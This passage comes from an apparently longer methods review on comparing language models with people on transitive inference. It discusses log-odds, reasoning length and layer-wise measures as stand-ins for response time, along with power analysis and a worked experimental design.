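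Finally, researchers need to check that the model can find each premise. Liu and colleagues point out that a wrong answer may come from poor recall or from poor reasoning. Even small reading errors add up when an answer depends on several premises. If a model misreads 2% of premises and guesses whenever it has misread one, it gets 99% right on neighbouring items but only 94% on items six steps apart, which would look like a weak reverse distance effect caused by reasoning. Researchers can estimate how much of the decline to expect from misreading by also asking about the stated premises in the same prompts.

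### What can stand in for response time

Response times revealed the distance effect in adults who made few mistakes. A model's response time is less useful because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, it depends more on hardware than on how much work the model does. Researchers have tried three substitutes.

Answer probabilities show how strongly a model prefers one answer after processing the prompt once. Probabilities close to 1 are hard to compare, so it helps to convert them to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). An increase from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point but raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9.

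Researchers can also use log-odds to remove a bias towards "yes". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% for a true statement and 60% for the same statement reversed. It answers "yes" both times and scores 50%. The log-odds of "yes" are 2.94 and 0.41. If the bias adds the same amount to both, half the difference between them measures the model's preference for the true order. Here that is 1.27, or 78% confidence without the bias, so the model's probabilities reflect the true order even though its score is at chance.

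A model's answer probabilities are only loosely analogous to people's response times, because a model does the same amount of computation for an easy question as for a hard one of the same length. The probabilities also depend on how developers trained the model. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used models without further fine-tuning because fine-tuned models may assign probability to words unrelated to the answer.

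Reasoning length is closer to response time, since a model can write more when a question is harder. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared the number of tokens a model wrote with the time people took on the same problems, using seven kinds of task, including transitive inference. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the correlation between the two measures for the model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across them. The correlation across tasks is less impressive than it looks, because it compares only seven averages. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89 within single tasks.

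Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the model may not need the reasoning it writes out. They varied how much gpt-oss-120b reasoned, from none to a high setting, and its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. They suggest that models write more on harder problems because their training data paired harder problems with longer solutions.

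Hu and Wang tested gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model. The reasoning setting changed the length of the text only modestly, so it works more as an upper limit than as a control. But length did follow difficulty, and the harder kind of sum took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Like people, gpt-oss-120b needed significantly more effort for sums with carrying when they were in digits, but the evidence for this was weak when they were in words. A crude habit of writing more on difficult-looking problems would not produce such a detailed pattern. A model could still have learned the pattern from finely graded examples, and the result does not show that the model uses the extra text.

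Cutting a model's reasoning short tests whether the model needs it. If accuracy on distant pairs recovers only when the model can write more, the extra text is helping it answer. Russin and colleagues used this method with a threshold of 90% of a model's best accuracy, but for a model whose best accuracy is 60%, that threshold is 54%, barely better than guessing. A fixed threshold, such as 85% correct, avoids this problem, and researchers can report separately the models that never reach it.

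Researchers also need to control for text length and wrong answers. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of choosing between possible explanations, people tended to take longer on longer problems (a correlation of 0.67), so the researchers removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. If a model makes more mistakes on distant pairs, its average reasoning length could rise with distance for that reason alone. Counting only correct answers, as psychologists usually do with response times, prevents this.

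Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found a difference between people and models that correlations across problems hide. Models tended to reason longer on the visual puzzles that took people longer. Among attempts at the same puzzle, however, people spent longer on the attempts that succeeded, while models wrote more when they failed. People may give up on a puzzle when they see no progress, but a model often continues writing. The result was less clear on relational problems, partly because each model made only five to eight errors.

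The third substitute is change across a network's layers. Hu and colleagues converted the state of each layer into word probabilities, as if it were the last layer. They recorded the layer from which the model consistently preferred the right answer, which they called the time to decision. They also measured how strongly the model favoured a tempting wrong answer before the final layer. For example, when asked for the capital of Illinois, a model might favour Chicago in its middle layers and Springfield at the end.

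The study tested 18 language models and two vision models on six kinds of task, none of them transitive inference. Its layer-by-layer measures often predicted people's accuracy and response times better than the final probabilities alone. Larger models were not always more like people, and on one task, sorting animals into categories, they predicted people's behaviour less well than smaller models did. In a transitive inference test, the method could show whether a model given "trucks are larger than windmills" first favours the real-world answer and changes later. But a model has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take longer over a harder question the way a person can. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it covers one pass through the network, not a long chain of thought.

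### When a model gets every answer right

In Jiang and Zhai's test, GPT-5.4 made almost no errors after long reasoning. When accuracy is this high, adding questions helps only a little in detecting an effect of distance. Researchers need about 760 independent questions at each distance to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 99% at distance 2 to 97% at distance 6. Detecting a fall from 99.9% to 99.8% would take more than 20,000 at each distance.

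Measuring how much a strong model needs to reason, or limiting its reasoning, is more practical. When GPT-5.4 had to answer immediately, it made enough mistakes to show an effect of distance. Longer orders also help if the questions leave out the first and last items.

Token counts are available for some models even when developers hide the reasoning itself, but these counts depend on more than a problem's difficulty. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that reasoning cost about three times as much for Gemini 2.5 Pro when one option was marked as the default. Comparisons of reasoning length therefore need identical wording and settings. Researchers can also give a model the same problem in several shuffled orders. If the model solves it in nine orders out of ten, it has a weakness that a single score of 90% or 100% would not locate.

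### From the same errors to the same process

A model's accuracy may rise with the distance between two items in the order, as people's does. Inferring from this that the model also places the items on a mental line assumes that the two patterns match, that a mental line causes the pattern in people, and that nothing else would cause it in the model.

Group averages can match even when individuals behave differently. If half of a group compares stored ranks and half walks from premise to premise, with the accuracies that Russin and colleagues' formulas gave earlier for nine items, the group's average accuracy rises from 80% at distance 2 to 86.5% at distance 6. This looks like an ordinary distance effect, although half the group does worse on distant items. Nearly half of Russin and colleagues' participants did not show the predicted pattern on both tests, so this is a practical concern.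 Averages over models have the same problem.

Psychologists also disagree about what causes the effect in people, and placing the items along a mental line is only one of several explanations. Researchers who find the same effect in a model therefore have no settled explanation to apply to it.

The assumption that nothing else would produce the pattern is the weakest of the three, since a model that only spots end items also produces a distance effect. Rane and colleagues make a similar point with animals. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample, and were right more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules instead of learning to match pictures. In another experiment, pigeons used different methods for the same task, memorising answers when there were 24 pictures and using a general rule when there were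 up to 768.

Language models may also resemble people because their training text probably includes the psychology papers. A model that recognises the five-item problem may answer the question about B and D correctly from memory. It is less likely to copy the distance effect from descriptions, because it would need to know the order to tell which pairs are near and make more mistakes on them. A model could more plausibly acquire a human-looking pattern from a learned habit of writing more on harder problems, as Vankov and colleagues suggest. Giving the items new names does not remove this habit, but using new kinds of order, with lengths and distances that psychologists have not tested, makes it harder for the model to rely on it.

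Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* that researchers who compare networks with people often neglect severe testing. As *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) explains, agreement with a claim is poor evidence if the test was very unlikely to show that the claim was wrong. A distance effect alone is a weak test of a mental line because many methods predict it, so researchers should look for cases where the methods predict different results.

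*Position* proposes five principles from animal research: design controls for rival explanations, vary the materials, study the kinds of mistake, keep behaviour separate from mechanism, and give the subject a fair chance to show what it can do. To keep behaviour separate from mechanism, Rane and colleagues recommend the word "functional". Biologists say that meerkats show functional teaching when they bring injured prey to their young, because the behaviour helps the young learn even if the adults do not know what their young know. Similarly, a model that passes a well-controlled test could be said to show functional transitive inference, without any claim about how it reaches its answers.

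Their conclusion about GPT-4o goes further than their evidence. They take its drop from 100% on simple problems to about 40% on the trained-pair task as a sign that it lacks a general ability for transitive inference. But the trained pairs do not determine the answer in that task, so the result shows only that GPT-4o did not assume an order, whereas monkeys and children usually act as if there is one.

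Rane and colleagues also answer the objection that language models are too unlike animals for these methods to be useful. They reply that animal researchers already use the same methods to study very different kinds of intelligence. Michael Frank, a developmental psychologist (not the Michael Frank of the midazolam experiment), makes a similar case for methods from research on children. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes him comparing the task to first contact with aliens, whose concepts a scientist would have to discover by experiment.

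This defends the methods, but not the inference from behaviour to process, which De Varda and colleagues do not make. According to Hu and Wang, De Varda and colleagues reply to critics that people and models distribute effort over problems in similar ways, which is a claim about what each system achieves, not the steps it follows. They add that a model's written reasoning need not reveal its computation, just as people's accounts of their own thinking need not reveal theirs. The critics are right that matching behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, but this does not count against the narrower claim.

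### An example design

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model links premises one at a time when it compares two items, and whether people do the same. A program generates 200 problems from a seed. Each uses invented names in a random order of height, and all the names have the same number of tokens for the model being tested. Every premise has the same form, "X is taller than Y". Each problem comes in three versions:

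- an order of 11 names, with 10 premises;
- the same order with 10 unrelated premises, which put 11 other names in a separate order;
- an order of 21 names, with 20 premises.

The two longer versions have the same number of premises, but the relevant order is shorter in one of them. Comparing them separates the effect of the order's length from the effect of the prompt's length.

The questions are about pairs centred on the middle name of the 11-name order: the fifth and seventh names (distance 2), the fourth and eighth (distance 4) and the third and ninth (distance 6). A question about the middle name and a neighbour (distance 1) checks whether the model can find a stated premise. Each prompt contains one question. The researchers ask each question in both directions and with two shuffles of the premises, and record τ, the number of non-match pairs and how far apart the relevant premises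 are in the text. This gives 200 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 9,600 prompts, or 800 for each distance in each version.

The model answers once immediately and once after reasoning freely. If the researchers can control the reasoning, they also cut it off at several lengths. Sixty adults each solve 48 problems, four for each combination of version and distance, and the premises stay on the screen until the person answers. The researchers set the criteria for excluding people before collecting data. They report the results with and without the excluded people and any models that fail the check.

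The three versions matter because different ways of using the premises require different amounts of work. The table shows how many premises each method uses at distances 2 and 6. The figures for a walk in a random direction are averages from Russin and colleagues' formula.

| Method | 11 names | 11 names, unrelated premises added | 21 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight from one item to the other | 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
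| Walk in a random direction | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 5.5, 6.5 |
| Put all the premises in order first | 10, 10 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

No one knows how many tokens or seconds a step takes, so the analysis compares patterns, not totals. A model that lists every premise first would write more in the longer versions, but the extra text would be the same length at every distance, so the effect of distance within each version would still be visible.

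For the immediate answers, the researchers take half the difference in log-odds between the two directions of each question. If this value rises with distance, the model is probably not linking premises one by one, and is more likely using something like stored ranks. For the longer answers, they predict the logarithm of the number of tokens in each correct answer from distance, version and the recorded features of the shuffle. They treat the 200 problems as a random sample, because the 48 answers to versions of one problem are not independent. They do the same with people's response times, and fit each model and each person separately before averaging.

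Even if people and a model both get every question right, they are probably using different methods if people slow down with distance while the model's reasoning grows only with the number of premises. Patterns that agree in all three versions are better evidence of a shared method than a single distance effect, though another method could still produce the same numbers. When the model's weights are available, researchers can then disable the attention heads that read the premises and see whether the effect of distance changes as it should if the model uses that method.
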